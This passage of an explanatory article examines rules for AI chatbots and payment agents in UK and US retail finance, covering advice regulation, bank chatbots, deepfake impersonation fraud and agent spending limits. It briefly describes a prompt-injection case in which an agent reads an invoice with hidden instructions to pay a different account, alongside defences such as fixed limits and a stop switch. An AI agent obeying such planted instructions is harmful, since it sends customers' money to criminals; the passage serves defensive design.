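However, not every helpful answer is regulated advice. For example, a suggestion to "consider a low-cost index fund" names no particular investment. Regulation also depends on whether someone carries on the activity "by way of business", and it is debatable how that applies to a company that sells a general writing and research tool. Mills wanted legal experts to examine this test as part of the review of chatbots.

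The FCA's distinction is easy to apply, but it is based on what a tool is for, while the risk depends more on what the tool tells people. It also disadvantages regulated firms, which feel unable to offer the personalised support that general chatbots can give, according to Freshfields. Users may therefore get the most direct recommendations from the services that protect them least. Full regulation, however, could lead chatbot companies to refuse all questions about money. A narrower rule could apply only when a chatbot recommends a specific product to someone after asking about their circumstances.

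### Rules in the United States

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a report on bank chatbots in June 2023. It estimated that 37 percent of Americans had used one in 2022 and found that the ten largest commercial banks all had them. Customers had complained about loops of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person.

The report warns that customers don't need legal language to use their legal rights. A customer who says "I never made this payment" can oblige the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days. If the chatbot responds with a link to a budgeting page, the bank may be breaking the law. Testers can check for this by describing disputed payments in everyday words and recording whether an investigation begins.

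The report created no new rules, and federal agencies have since moved away from writing them. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects in May 2025. A month later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped a proposal on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or influences investors' behaviour. Mills describes a federal preference for light regulation, a growing variety of state laws, and financial regulators that mostly rely on existing frameworks.

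Those frameworks still impose duties. A registired investment adviser must act in its clients' interests even if software gives the advice, and a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends an investment. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

General chatbots raise much the same dispute in the US as in the UK. US law doesn't treat publishers of impersonal investment commentary as advisers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied this exception to newsletters. A chatbot that tailors its answer to one person's savings looks much less like a newsletter, but the case concerned print publications, so it doesn't settle how the law applies to chatbots.

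### Fraud by impersonation

Fraudsters can impersonate a bank to its customers or a customer to the bank. In 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors that year, though many of those scams didn't involve AI.

Mills expects AI to make such fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive by 2030. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) adds that the harm will spread across banks, online platforms, telephone companies and payment systems, so no single firm will see all of it. For example, a bank may notice an unusual payment without knowing about the fake advertisement that led to it.

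A bank can make its chatbot harder to imitate by keeping it inside the banking app and never letting it ask for a password or one-time code. A customer who gets a message that appears to be from the bank can then open the app and check. The chatbot also shouldn't accept a familiar voice as proof of identity, because software can clone voices. A payment to a new recipient needs a separate confirmation on a device the customer has already registered, and a large one may justify a delay.

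These checks won't stop someone who believes the fraudster and confirms every step. The chatbot can ask what the payment is for and whether anyone has told the customer to lie to the bank. A frightened customer may still lie, so the chatbot should bring in a trained person at any sign of coaching. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it.

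### Agents that move money

AI agents can now trade and make payments on people's behalf without asking about each transaction. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that at least ten brokers and platform suppliers connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. In March, one of them, eToro, began letting investors delegate trades to their own agents. Mills notes that Alipay, a Chinese payment service, processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week in February.

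British consumers are more cautious. In Mills's survey, 36 percent would use AI that only assists them, 30 percent AI that acts with their permission, and 20 percent AI that acts on its own within set goals.

An agent can lose money because it makes a mistake or because a criminal tricks it. For instance, it might read an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions helps, but it may still follow them. The payment system should therefore enforce limits that the agent can't change, including who it may pay, how much it may spend per payment and per day, and when its authority expires.

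The daily limit matters as much as the limit per payment. An agent that may spend £50 at a time could empty a £3,000 account in 60 payments. If it also has a daily limit of £100 and the user notices the problem after three days, the loss is at most £300. The user also needs a way to stop the agent immediately without having to ask the agent.

It is less clear who pays for a loss. US law limits customers' liability for unauthorised transfers, but the limit generally doesn't cover transfers by someone they gave their card or login to, unless they had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. How this applies to a software agent is uncertain. The UK's reimbursement rules are written for cases where a fraudster deceives the customer, so they may not fit a case where the fraudster deceived only the agent. Freshfields expect that if firms can't allocate responsibility for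 losses caused by an outside agent, they will make a person confirm each step, which removes much of the convenience.

According to EconoTimes, the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability. It published its expectations for developers of financial agents in November 2026. These require firms to communicate transparently, according to *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

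Even a secure agent with clear authority can pursue the wrong goal. If the person with £3,000 tells an agent only to "get the best interest on my savings", it may keep moving the money to whichever account pays most while the card still charges 24 percent. The agent should ask about debts when the user sets the goal, and ask again when their circumstances change.
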